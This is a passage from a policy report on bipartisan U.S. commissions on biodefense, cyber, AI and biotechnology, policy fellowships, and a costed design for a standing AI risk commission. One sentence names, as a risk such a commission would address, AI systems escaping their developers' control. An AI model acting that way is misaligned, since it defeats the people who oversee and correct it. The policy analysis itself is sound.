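The post of national cyber director still exists, and the Senate confirmed the third person to hold it in August 2025. Ma says that the office can review departments' cyber budgets but cannot make them fit together. The power to review budgets is much more than biodefense has, but the inability to make them fit together is the same weakness that the Biodefense Commission found in biodefense.

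By the time of the cuts, three of the Solarium Commission's four legislators had left Congress, including both Republicans, Gallagher and Sasse. Only King remained, and he was an independent who sat with the minority. Gallagher and Sasse would have been the natural people to try to protect the agency from a president of their own party, though they might not have succeeded. Ridge, Greenwood and Daschle, by contrast, have served on the Biodefense Commission since 2014, and their seats don't depend on winning elections.

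CSC 2.0 retained some of the commission's authority by keeping its name, Mark Montgomery as executive director, and King as an adviser. It is housed at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank that many Republicans trust. CPO Magazine noted that the 2025 assessment broke with earlier general support for the administration's policies. The host probably made that criticism more believable, because few people would expect it to attack a Republican president for partisan reasons. CyberScoop's *US ‘slipping’ on cybersecurity, annual Cyberspace Solarium Commission report concludes* led with the call to reverse the administration's cuts.

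The AI commission's successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, has more money and a less specific mission. Schmidt founded it in October 2021, the month the commission closed, and it belongs to his family's foundation. It has about 50 staff, and its board includes Work, former Republican House Armed Services Committee chairman Mac Thornberry, and former officials from the Obama and Trump administrations. It studies how the United States can compete in many technologies, so it is closer to an ordinary think tank than to a body that follows up on one report. Schmidt both chairs and funds it, so it depends on him even more than the Biodefense Commission depends on Open Philanthropy.

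The biotechnology commission has not yet named a successor. In the September newsletter, its executive director, Caitlin Frazer, wrote that it would soon "disappear into the sunset" and asked each supporting organization to think of one new action to take in 2027. That is a weak substitute for a staff, because Young, Padilla, Bice and Khanna can keep introducing bills, but nobody will have the job of reminding them which recommendations are still outstanding.

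A statutory commission that later moves to a private host seems to gain access and legislators at the start and persistence afterward. But how the successor uses the inherited name matters at least as much as the name itself. The Graham-Talent WMD Commission took the same route, and its private successor had little effect on policy.

### Industry seats and closed meetings

The AI commission drew the most criticism of the four, partly because of its members. Its 15 members included people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. All four companies stood to gain if the government bought more AI, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had sought a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. In its final report in March 2021, quoted by HSToday, the commission told the country to "invest what it takes" to stay ahead. Schmidt also invested in AI companies while he was chairman. His spokesperson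 later said he had followed all the commission's rules.

Defenders of the membership reasonably argue that in 2019 most of the people who knew how to build large AI systems worked for a few companies. A commission without them would have had to learn the subject from witnesses employed by the same firms. But four seats is a lot for companies with such similar interests, and a company's scientist could have contributed expertise without a vote, in a seat like those of the Biodefense Commission's ex officio members. That Commission did, however, make Greenwood of BIO a full commissioner.

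The other complaint was about secrecy. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked the commission for its records and access to its meetings, and then sued. The government argued that the commission was not an agency covered by the Freedom of Information Act. In December 2019 federal judge Trevor McFadden ruled that it was. The government then argued that a body covered by that act could not also be an advisory committee with a duty to meet in public. McFadden rejected this argument too in June 2020, and the commission began to open its full meetings.

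The commission's practical defense for closing its meetings was better than its legal one. By November 2019 it had received more than 200 briefings, including classified ones that it could not have held in public, and that month it also organized a public conference. Neither fact explains why it needed to close the unclassified discussions. Some of the records EPIC obtained are dull. NSCAI's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), for example, is a set of slides giving the commission's legal mandate and deadlines, including an October 2020 deadline for the final report, which came out five months later.

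Congress put the biotechnology commission in the legislative branch, where neither the records law nor the open-meetings law applies. Whether or not Congress intended it, an outside group can't bring the same lawsuit against that commission. The Biodefense Commission is a private body and isn't legally required to hold public meetings either, but it has held them since 2014 and posts recordings. It has been more open than the public commission that went to court over its legal duties.

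The small budget and short schedule may have encouraged the AI commission to rely on people who already knew the subject. C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019) answered "probably not." Ten million dollars was still more than the Study Panel and its successor received from Open Philanthropy in their first six years.

### Overlapping people and missing failures

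These four bodies are too similar, and their memberships overlap too much, to count as separate tests of the design. Susan Brooks, Margaret Hamburg, Raj Panjabi and Asha George all belong to both the Biodefense Commission and the CSIS Alliance, and Brooks co-chaired the earlier CSIS commission with Gerberding. Schmidt led the AI commission and now sits on the biotechnology commission, as NSCEB's *About the Commissioners* shows. If two of these groups succeed, the reason may be a few capable people who know each other rather than the rules for appointing them.

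The comparison also leaves out forgotten commissions. A dozen others may have had paired chairs, sitting legislators and public money and still produced nothing, and those features would then look much less valuable. Tama's study of 51 commissions is therefore a better guide to a commission's chances of success, although it offers little evidence on private bodies.

The commissions' different subjects could explain their results just as well. The Solarium and biotechnology commissions both framed their work as competition with foreign rivals, especially China, which appeals to both parties and fits easily into a defense bill. Many of the biotechnology proposals would also help an industry grow. Much of biodefense instead involves hospitals, farms and health departments, and the committees that oversee them don't have a bill that Congress passes every year.

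The effect of sitting legislators is particularly hard to isolate. Both commissions with good adoption figures had four, but Congress also created both and gave them public money and a right to information. The AI commission had the legal status but no sitting legislators, and the reverse was true of the earlier CSIS commission. Those two cases could help separate the effects, but neither has an adoption count to compare with the others.

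Researchers could learn more by comparing recommendations within a single commission. The Solarium Commission's 82 recommendations went to many different committees, and its legislators sat on only some of those committees. If the recommendations sent to their committees became law much more often than equally difficult ones sent elsewhere, the legislators were probably the reason. CSC 2.0 has published a grade for every recommendation in every year since 2021, which is most of the data such a study would need.

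## Training policy experts

Several people belong to more than one of these commissions, and nearly all of them learned the work in government before they joined. Before Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the Study Panel in 2015, the panel's staff told it that turnover in Congress had left fewer members who cared strongly about biosecurity and had an aide for it. Open Philanthropy thought the panel might build capacity for later policy changes even if it changed no policy itself, and it planned to ask what evidence the panel had of this. The Commission has since kept many experienced people involved in biodefense, but there is little sign that it has trained new ones.

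### Careers in and out of government

Five people show how the Commission and the government exchange staff and advisers.

| Person | Before | At the Commission | Afterward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robert Kadlec | Senior biodefense adviser in the White House, 2007–2009 | Staff director, 2014 to early 2015 | Senate intelligence committee staff, 2015–2017; assistant secretary of health and human services, August 2017 to January 2021; assistant secretary at the Pentagon by 2026 |
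| Lisa Monaco | White House homeland security adviser, 2013–2017 | Commissioner, 2019 to early 2021 | Deputy attorney general, April 2021 to January 2025 |
| Ken Wainstein | White House homeland security adviser, 2008 | Commissioner, 2014 to June 2022 | Under secretary of homeland security, June 2022 to January 2025; commissioner again since March 2025 |
| Gerald Parker | Senior posts in the Army, the health department and the Pentagon | Ex officio member, 2015 to 2025 | National Security Council, early 2025 to July 2025 |
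| Raj Panjabi | National Security Council, until August 2023 | Ex officio member from November 2023, then commissioner | Still serving |

All five were senior officials before they arrived. The CV that Kadlec (2022) gave a House committee includes weapons inspections in Iraq, three years with the CIA and the drafting of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006, which created the health department post he later held. It does not mention the Study Panel. In 2025, senators asked him what qualified him to oversee nuclear, chemical and biological defense at the Pentagon, and his answer in *Advance Policy Questions for Robert P. Kadlec* doesn't mention the panel either. He got the job, and the Department of War's *Assistant Secretary of War for Nuclear Deterrence, Chemical and Biological Defense Policy* names him as the office's leader. The panel took up only a few months of a career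 that he put at 41 years, so he may have left it out for lack of room, but he evidently didn't think he needed it as a credential.

His departure also had a drawback. Open Philanthropy had become interested in the panel partly because people it consulted spoke well of Kadlec, and he left after it had decided to make the grant. A commission whose staff leave for government has to replace them, and this one had very few to begin with.

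The case for training is stronger for Monaco and Wainstein, who had both worked mainly in law enforcement and national security. HSToday reported that Monaco had spent 15 years at the Justice Department and the FBI before moving to the White House. A commissioner who attends four or five public meetings a year hears dozens of specialists on vaccines, farm diseases and laboratory safety, which is a useful education for a former prosecutor. However, Monaco returned to the Justice Department and Wainstein took an intelligence job, so neither post depended mainly on what they had learned about biology.

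Parker is the best example of someone from the Commission moving to a job in its field. In 2025, CBS News and other outlets reported that he would lead the White House pandemic office. A former leader of that office wrote in Think Global Health that the appointment never took effect and that Parker instead became senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response at the National Security Council. Ashish Jha, who had coordinated President Biden's COVID-19 response, told CBS that he had criticized many of Trump's appointments but "this one is a very good choice."

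Parker had earned that kind of praise through decades of public service under both parties. He worked for the health department during the pandemic, as a senior adviser in Kadlec's office from August 2020, according to the National Academies' *Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases and 21st Century Health Threats*. His White House team slowly shrank, and he resigned in July 2025. He returned to Texas A&M and now chairs that National Academies committee. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports that the administration later put Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, in charge of the pandemic office and brought the epidemiologist Rachel Idowu back to the National Security Council. Neither appears on the Commission's lists of members, advisers or staff.

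Brooks, Upton and Eshoo promoted the Commission's work in Congress years before they joined it. When Brooks joined, Lieberman said in a statement carried by HSToday that she had ensured many recommendations from the 2015 Blueprint made it into legislation. The panel's report probably gave all three some useful material. But some of the relationships the Commission depends on are older than the Commission. Eshoo had backed the 2006 preparedness law that Kadlec drafted, and the Commission says that one of her priorities in it was a new federal agency to develop vaccines and drugs.

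### Junior posts at the Commission

The Commission has few junior posts. The clearest one is an internship, which the Study Panel already had in 2015. The Atlantic Council advertised it again for fall 2026, at $18.50 an hour for at least four days a week in the Washington office. Applicants had to be recent graduates, graduate students or undergraduates in at least their third year. They didn't need biodefense experience, but the advertisement listed majors such as biology, government and security studies as preferred.

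The Commission's internship would give a beginner a fair sample of policy work. Interns help research and draft reports, prepare talking points, summarize hearings and take the Commission's recommendations to Congress. An intern at a large think tank might spend months on just one of these tasks. But the term is short, and the advertised position comes with no promise of a later job or a placement in government.

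The people just above the interns have mostly arrived with experience. Robert Bradley, who manages the Commission's relations with policymakers, had been a legislative assistant and professional staff member for the Senate's homeland security committee, according to the Atlantic Council's *Robert Bradley*. John O'Brien is a better example of learning on the job, since he rose from research associate in 2021 to associate director in 2026. The CV that George (2025) gave a House committee lists a scientific article on the origins of viruses that she wrote with O'Brien and another researcher, and forecasts of biological threats that she wrote with O'Brien and Bradley. Being named on published work helps her staff's policy careers, but one or two people in five years is a very small training program.

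George's career follows the older pattern. She wrote most of a bipartisan House bill on weapons of mass destruction in 2010, then spent four years at a government contractor. She has also taught congressional staff. Her CV lists talks called "Biodefense 101" in 2019 and 2025, and one on the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act in 2023. These talks probably reached more future policymakers than the internship has, though an aide can't learn much more from an introductory talk than whom to call.

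A commission with enough money and staff can offer more than this. The federal biotechnology commission has advertised internships, as well as fellowships in policy, legislative affairs and communications for people with one to five years' experience. The people it trains will have to find somewhere else to do this work when the commission closes.

### Programs built for training

Fellowships in biosecurity, national security and AI policy train far more people each year than the Commission does. The table compares four of them, using figures from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2025); Partnership for Secure America's *Congressional Partnership Program*; TechCongress (2026); and, for the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers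 Understand A.I.?* (2023) and Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

| Program | Who takes part | Length | Size | Reported results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity | Professionals and doctoral students from many countries | One year, part-time, with three workshops of several days | 25 chosen from more than 270 applicants for 2026 | More than 330 alumni |
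| Congressional Partnership Program | Staff who already work for Congress | Part-time, with evening events and a weekend retreat | More than 800 people since 2009 | Past participants all rated it positively |
| TechCongress | Early- and mid-career technologists | About a year in a congressional office | 16 in 2026; more than 130 in all | 35 alumni became congressional staff |
| Horizon | People with expertise in emerging technology | One or two years in a policy job | More than a dozen AI fellows in October 2023 | Everyone who had finished stayed in policy or public service |

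The Emerging Leaders fellowship is the closest to the Commission's subject. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security took 31 people from more than 300 applicants for 2025. Applicants write a statement and an essay on a biosecurity issue, and send two letters of recommendation and a short video. According to the Center's *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Fellowship*, the selectors also try to get a range of places, technical skills and experience, but political party is not listed among these factors.

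That makes sense for an international program whose 2026 class includes people from the European Commission and the UK Cabinet Office. The class also has fellows from the State Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but nobody from the office of a member of Congress. Fellows keep their jobs, so the program mostly improves the knowledge and contacts of people already in the field. Lauren Sauer of the University of Nebraska Medical Center, a former fellow, now sits on the National Academies committee that Parker chairs.

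Partnership for a Secure America works on the problem that the Biodefense Commission was designed to solve. It divides each group of congressional aides evenly between the parties and holds its discussions off the record. One year's program included negotiation training from former congressional negotiators and a simulated National Security Council meeting run by people who had worked there. An aide who has argued through a simulated crisis with someone from the other party has a reason to call that person about a real bill. But the program covers foreign policy and national security in general, so participants may learn nothing about viruses or AI models.

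TechCongress teaches people who know the technology how Congress works. Its 2026 fellows spent three weeks studying subjects such as committee powers, memo writing and hearing planning, then interviewed with offices that wanted help. Equal numbers of fellows join Democratic and Republican offices. Five fellows moved into permanent congressional jobs after the 2025 program. One went to work on AI and export controls for the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis, and another went to work for the Democratic representative Jan Schakowsky.

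The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, aims its AI policy fellowship at conservatives. The fellowship may reach people who wouldn't apply to a program they considered liberal. It can't provide the friendships across parties that Partnership for a Secure America tries to create, but AI policy probably needs both kinds of program.

### Whether the fellowships work

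The published results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that the fellowships work. About a quarter of TechCongress fellows have gone on to permanent jobs in Congress, which is the most demanding measure because those jobs are hard to get. Horizon's perfect record was reported by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, while it was recommending that its readers donate, and "policy and public service roles" is a broad category. People who apply for a policy fellowship generally want a policy career, and many would have found one without help.

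A better evaluation would compare alumni with finalists who were turned down. *The Impact of Postgraduate Health Technology Innovation Training* did this for a Stanford fellowship in medical technology. Among people who weren't practicing clinicians, 72 percent of 61 alumni had become managers or risen higher, compared with 48 percent of 93 rejected finalists. The selectors may have chosen finalists who were already likelier to succeed, so the fellowship might not have caused the whole gap. Even so, the comparison is much more informative than a count of successful alumni. The Emerging Leaders program turns down more than 240 people a year and could make a similar comparison. A program that couldn't decide between its last few finalists could draw lots, which would make the comparison fairer.

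None of this would measure whether fellows are credible to both parties. Someone would have to ask the host offices and offices of the other party whether they trusted a fellow's advice and later used it.

### The dispute over Horizon

Horizon's fellows became controversial in October 2023, when Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen of them to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico stressed the foundation's ties to leading AI companies. It suggested that the network was pushing policymakers to focus on the risk of an AI catastrophe, possibly at the expense of other problems, and that this focus might benefit those companies.

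The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that if the government required a license to build powerful AI systems, only a few rich companies could meet the conditions, and the rule would protect them from competitors. The New American, a magazine owned by the right-wing John Birch Society, repeated her argument and the reply from Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy. Levine said that the foundation and Horizon were separate. He said Horizon's founders had been consultants to Open Philanthropy when they started the fellowship, but only until they could set up their own organization and pay the fellows directly. He also denied that the foundation had a say in screening, training or placing fellows.

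Levine's reply addresses the most serious version of the charge, that a donor was choosing advisers for Congress. It doesn't fully answer the milder version, because a foundation that picks which fellowship to fund can influence which experts are available, even if it never sees an application. To show that this had distorted policy, the critics would have needed examples of fellows changing what their offices did in ways that favored the foundation's views over the member's own.

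Some of the coverage also exaggerated the secrecy. Fortune (2023) said the network was "covertly" wielding influence, but Horizon had publicly announced that its 2023 fellows were starting work in government and think tanks. Most voters probably never saw that announcement, and an office that hosts a fellow could do more to disclose who pays the fellow's salary.

Conservative outlets soon presented the story as one about the left. The Daily Caller News Foundation called Open Philanthropy "left-wing" in the first sentence of its article. In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* covered Horizon's placements again and linked its funders to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. Some critics therefore thought Horizon served large companies, while others thought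 it served liberal donors.

The Biodefense Commission and the Emerging Leaders fellowship take money from this foundation too, but neither seems to have attracted this much hostility. Their subject was less fashionable in 2023. The Commission also makes its case from outside, under the names of people whose politics are well known, while a fellow works inside an office and helps write its memos.

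Balanced placements may not protect a fellowship from such attacks. Kabbany, who edits a conservative news site about universities, told a House committee that her site had looked into 112 winners of the Truman scholarship, a federal award for students who plan careers in public service. It found 42 with ties to Democratic politicians or liberal groups and only four who had worked for Republicans or conservative organizations. It couldn't classify the other 66, so the imbalance might be smaller. But a critic could do the same with any fellowship that publishes its fellows' names. TechCongress balances the offices that receive its fellows, but the fellows may not come equally from both parties.

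### What a commission could add

A standing commission could give fellows sponsors whom both parties know. If a former committee chairman from each party interviewed a candidate together, a wary office could call whichever of them it trusted. Upton or Eshoo could serve as a reference for the House Energy and Commerce Committee today. They would have less influence with offices that distrust their wing of the party. They would also need to spend enough time with a fellow to give an honest reference, because offices would soon stop trusting a commissioner who signed form letters for people he had met once.

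Fellows could also learn to draft policy for people who disagree with each other. At the Commission, a junior researcher could write a recommendation, find out why one chair couldn't defend it, and revise it until both could. The researcher could then take it to congressional staff, who might point out that it amends the wrong law. TechCongress fellows work more closely with legislation, but usually for one party and for only a year. A commission with a long list of unfinished proposals could let someone follow one proposal for several years.

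A commission of this kind would be a poor place to learn the science. The Commission's staff are too few to teach virology or machine learning, and its public meetings assume that the audience knows the basics. It also cannot give fellows the experience of working for a legislator who has to vote on a deadline and explain the vote to constituents. A sensible arrangement would place fellows in Congress or an agency first and bring them to a commission afterward.

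The commission could then keep them in the field when power changes hands. Wainstein rejoined the Biodefense Commission less than two months after his government job ended. But commissioners serve part-time and can usually earn a living elsewhere, while a young aide who has lost a job needs a salary. The Trump administration inherited six staff members at the White House pandemic office, and all had left by the end of June 2025. The Biodefense Commission had five staff members around that time, so hiring those six would have more than doubled its staff.

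## A standing bipartisan commission on AI risk

Congress has had no general commission on AI since the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence closed in 2021. Legislators and former officials have proposed several successors, and one private group has a Democrat and a Republican as chairs. But nobody has set up a standing body for the most serious risks, which include AI systems that help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and systems that escape their developers' control.

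### Attempts since 2023

The *National AI Commission Act* (U.S. Congress, 2023) has the most detailed plan for party balance. Three House members introduced it in June 2023: Ted Lieu, a California Democrat; Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican; and Anna Eshoo, who joined the Biodefense Commission two years later. Their commission would have had 20 members, ten from each side. The leader of each party in each chamber would have chosen three, and the president eight. To keep the sides equal, each of the opposing party's two leaders would have given the president a list of five names, and the president would have had to choose two from each list. This would have prevented a president from packing the commission, but the president could still have passed over his or her harshest critics on the lists.

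The bill also limited how many members could share a professional background, which the Biodefense Commission doesn't do. Members could come from technical work on AI, civil society, industry and the workforce, or government, but no one background could make up a majority. The members would have elected two chairs, one from each party's appointees. The chairs didn't have to belong to those parties, so a scientist with no known politics could have co-chaired the commission.

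The sponsors' weakest choice was to decide in advance that AI needed new regulation. The commission's final report had to recommend a "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework," so anyone who thought existing law was enough had a reason to oppose the commission itself. LegiScan's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) lists six Democratic and five Republican sponsors, but it records no action after the bill was introduced and referred to the House science committee on the same day.

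The Senate tried a less formal approach with the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, led by the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. The group aimed to supplement the regular committees because no single committee had authority over all of AI. It heard from experts in 2023 and published a roadmap in 2024. Much of this took place in private, which Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call a consequential mistake. Merve Hickok had endorsed the 2023 commission bill in the sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (Rep. Lieu's office), partly because she thought it would let the public take part.

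In the House, Lieu and the California Republican Jay Obernolte led a task force of legislators that reported in December 2024. Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* lists its seven principles, which include protecting people from AI's harms, leaving regulation to the agencies that already oversee each industry, and taking "an incremental approach." The left-leaning Center for American Progress, in *CAP Commends Bipartisan Report on Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence*, praised the task force for seeking common ground on privacy, worker protections and discrimination. But the Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (CRA, 2024) lists a recommendation that Congress keep monitoring AI's effects on industry and the nation. Legislators from both parties could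 agree on that recommendation because it required little of anyone.

### Two commissions on jobs

The two newest commissions focus on employment. In March, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced the *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). Obernolte and the Democrat Sara Jacobs followed with a House version in April, according to *Rep. Obernolte, Rep. Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American Workers* (Rep. Obernolte's office, 2026).

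Their commission would have ten voting members. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would choose three each, and the two minority leaders two each, so a party that controlled both chambers would get six seats. That would have favored Republicans when Warner and Rounds introduced the bill, but would favor Democrats from January 2027. The sponsors partly offset this by requiring one chair from each party, both of whom would sign any subpoena. Each leader would have to choose one sitting legislator from a relevant committee, the kind of member who helped the Solarium Commission most.

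Under the bill, the commission couldn't accept gifts of money, and leaders couldn't appoint anyone with a personal or financial interest in its work. But the federal laws on open records and open advisory meetings wouldn't apply to it, and people who objected to Schumer's private forums would probably object to that too.

The closest existing copy of the Biodefense Commission is a private commission on AI and work. According to the Urban Institute's *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce homepage*, its chairs are Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a former Republican Speaker. The Urban Institute and the conservative American Enterprise Institute host it. Ryan presents the pairing as a sign that AI's effect on work concerns everyone, regardless of party. The commission plans to spend a year writing policy guides for several possible futures,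 and it invites foundations, companies and individuals to fund the work.

The pairing of hosts improves on the Biodefense Commission's current arrangement, but the choice of chairs repeats one of that commission's weaknesses. Ryan left Congress in January 2019 and has openly criticized President Trump, so he may reassure only the same Republicans that Tom Ridge does.

### Plans for the Congress that sits from January 2027

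Most proposals in late 2026 are for congressional committees rather than commissions. In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan Senate select committee (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). After Democrats won both chambers in November, AI became an issue in the contest for Senate majority leader. Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer, promised a bipartisan joint committee of the two chambers (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The Center for American Progress made a similar proposal in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, mainly because of the danger from AI systems that do AI research.

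Senator Elissa Slotkin went further in December. She called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models and for a joint committee like the one that oversaw nuclear energy from 1946, according to *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026). Slotkin (2026) wrote that the new committee should have full power to pass laws and oversee the industry. The earlier committee had unusual power to send bills to both chambers, but by the time Congress abolished it in 1977, critics thought it had become too protective of the nuclear industry.

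The main proposal for a commission came from Zoë Baird, who had advised Raimondo at the Commerce Department. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, wants committee leaders, former officials, companies, public interest groups and independent experts to produce a first report within six months. They would answer four questions:

- What should the federal government do, and what abilities does it need?
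- What do developers and users of AI owe the public, and how should the government enforce it?
- How should companies, agencies and allies share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

Baird also gives the best precedent for starting with a private commission. In 2002 the Markle Foundation, which she then led, set up a task force on how intelligence agencies should share information. It produced a plan in six months, agencies began to adopt it, and the 9/11 Commission later took up its ideas, some of which became law. Baird is praising her own foundation's work, and the September 11 attacks had already convinced almost everyone that the agencies had to change. Still, if Congress takes a year to create a statutory AI commission, a private one could develop ideas for it in the meantime.

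All six of these proposals came from Democrats or from people at a left-leaning think tank. One had an openly partisan purpose. In a letter to Schumer and Van Hollen, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado suggested a select committee that would, among other things, help by "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). A Republican who read the letter would have good reason to question whether the committee was meant to serve both parties.

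| Body or proposal | Party balance | Time allowed | After its first report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National AI Commission Act, 2023 | 10–10 | Reports 6, 12 and 24 months after the last appointment | Would close within 30 days of its third report |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act, 2026 | 6–4 if one party controls both chambers | Reports 7 and 13 months after the law passes | Would close 120 days after its final report |
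| Raimondo–Ryan commission | One chair and one host on each side | One year | No plan announced |
| Baird's commission | "Bipartisan," with no numbers | Six months to a first report | Not specified |

A congressional committee would last longer than most of these, but its majority and much of its staff could change after any election. A private commission could keep the same people across elections and provide the committee with witnesses and draft bills. The commission would therefore be more useful if Congress created a committee.

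### What voters and legislators think

A large majority of Americans support some kind of AI regulation. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI systems. More than half thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 74 percent didn't trust the leaders of AI companies. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

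The first figure is so high that most people in both parties must have wanted guardrails. Suppose three in ten of those polled were Republicans. Even if everyone who didn't ask for guardrails was a Republican, at least 70 percent of Republicans still wanted them. The same calculation shows little about trust in company leaders, since the 26 percent who didn't express distrust could include most of the Republicans. "Guardrails" is also vague, and people who agree on wanting them may disagree about almost any particular rule.

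Recorded votes on AI safety are much rarer. The clearest vote on AI regulation came in July 2025, when senators voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have discouraged states for years from regulating AI. That vote let states act without requiring senators to accept a federal rule, so they could support it because they feared AI, wanted to protect children or musicians, or disliked federal interference.

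By September 2026, senators from both parties were trying to agree on AI legislation. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive while Trump remained opposed to regulation. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, wrote that senators might not even manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

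The House formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, chaired by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. Wheatley (2026), in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, called it surprising that seven of its 26 members were Republicans, given the White House's position. But the House has more than 200 Republicans, so the caucus is evidence that some are willing to work on the subject, and weaker evidence that the party has changed its mind.

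Each party is also divided. Among Republicans, Hawley wants a vote that his party's president doesn't seem to want. Thomas Massie of Kentucky, who is leaving the House, distrusts both regulators and companies. He expects technology executives to write the rules that govern them, and doubts that Congress will ever "bite the hand that feeds it." On the Democratic side, Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the party, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Whitesides says the choice between doing nothing and banning AI is a false one. Hickenlooper would consider banning AI systems that improve themselves, but also wants to promote competition and openly shared models.

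These divisions make a commission harder to assemble but more useful. By Hickenlooper's count, Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join them, and Trump would still have to sign the bill. A commission therefore most needs to reach a few dozen Republicans who worry about AI but don't want to give Democrats a victory.

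### One design, with numbers

The table uses the Biodefense Commission's grants to estimate the cost of a private commission with ten commissioners (including a chair from each party), six technical advisers, two hosts and six staff. The most recent known grant was worth $2.3 million a year. If 49 percent still went to salaries, as in the 2016 plan, and was split among the five people on staff in May 2025, each cost about $225,000 a year, presumably including benefits. The table uses that figure for experienced staff and takes its last two items from the 2016 plan. The other rates are assumptions.

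| Item | Basis | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four experienced staff | $225,000 each | $900,000 |
| Two junior staff | $100,000 each, including benefits | $200,000 |
| Ten commissioners | $20,000 each for four meetings and the reading | $200,000 |
| Six technical advisers | 15 paid days each at $1,500 a day | $135,000 |
| Communications and policy support | 25% of $2.3 million | $575,000 |
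| Travel, administration and catering | 9% of $2.3 million | $207,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2,217,000** |

One fewer experienced person and one fewer junior would lower the cost to about $1.9 million, and one more of each would raise it to about $2.5 million. This is a rough estimate, since the percentages are ten years old and the Biodefense Commission has other donors. Technical staff may cost more in AI, where they could earn far more at a company. If two of the four experienced people cost 50% more, the total would be about $2.4 million. Open Philanthropy later put the budget for the Study Panel's whole first phase at $600,000, so the AI version would cost nearly four times that every year.

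The paired chairs are the easiest part of the design to copy, but an AI commission would probably need a different type of person in those roles. When Ridge and Lieberman started, the main divisions in biodefense were between agencies and committees. An AI commission would need a Republican whom Trump's supporters still trust and a Democrat whom both supporters and opponents of a pause in AI development would listen to. Two well-liked centrists would be easier to recruit, but they would mostly persuade people who were already willing to cooperate.

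The AI commission should keep the custom of party balance for its other eight commissioners, but the Biodefense Commission's long vacancies suggest that it should make the custom a written rule. A simple rule would give each side five of the ten seats and require the commission to fill a vacancy from the same side within six months. The commission could also adopt the 2023 bill's limit on backgrounds, so that no more than five of the ten commissioners had spent their careers in government. It could ask each of the four party leaders in Congress to suggest names. Leaders who had suggested a commissioner would find it harder to dismiss the report, though they might suggest people mainly for their loyalty.

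An AI risk commission should include one sitting legislator from each party, such as Moran and Whitesides, whereas the Biodefense Commission has none. The commission could not pay them and would have to check congressional ethics rules before appointing them.

The technical advisers would attend meetings and check drafts without voting, as the Biodefense Commission's ex officio members do. Most of that commission's original advisers stayed for almost nine years. Two-year terms would be safer for AI, because someone who last trained or tested a model nine years ago would be a poor guide to current ones. The AI commission could limit employees of AI developers to two of the six places, reserve two for people who test models independently, and list every adviser's employer in every report. Listing employers would be easy and would have made the EcoHealth connection much less awkward.

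The Raimondo–Ryan pairing is a better model for hosting the commission than the Biodefense Commission's single centrist institution, especially on AI risk, where a suspicious office will look for hidden loyalties. Working with two hosts would take more time, and the hosts would have to agree in advance that neither could edit a report.

The staff's continuity would be even more valuable in AI than in biodefense, because so much happens in AI between elections. But four generalists can't test a frontier model. They would have to rely on companies, university researchers, or the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Baird describes as part of an agency that builds standards and does not regulate. Having a director and a deputy from opposite parties would also help, since they would deal with congressional offices every week, while the chairs would appear a few times a year.

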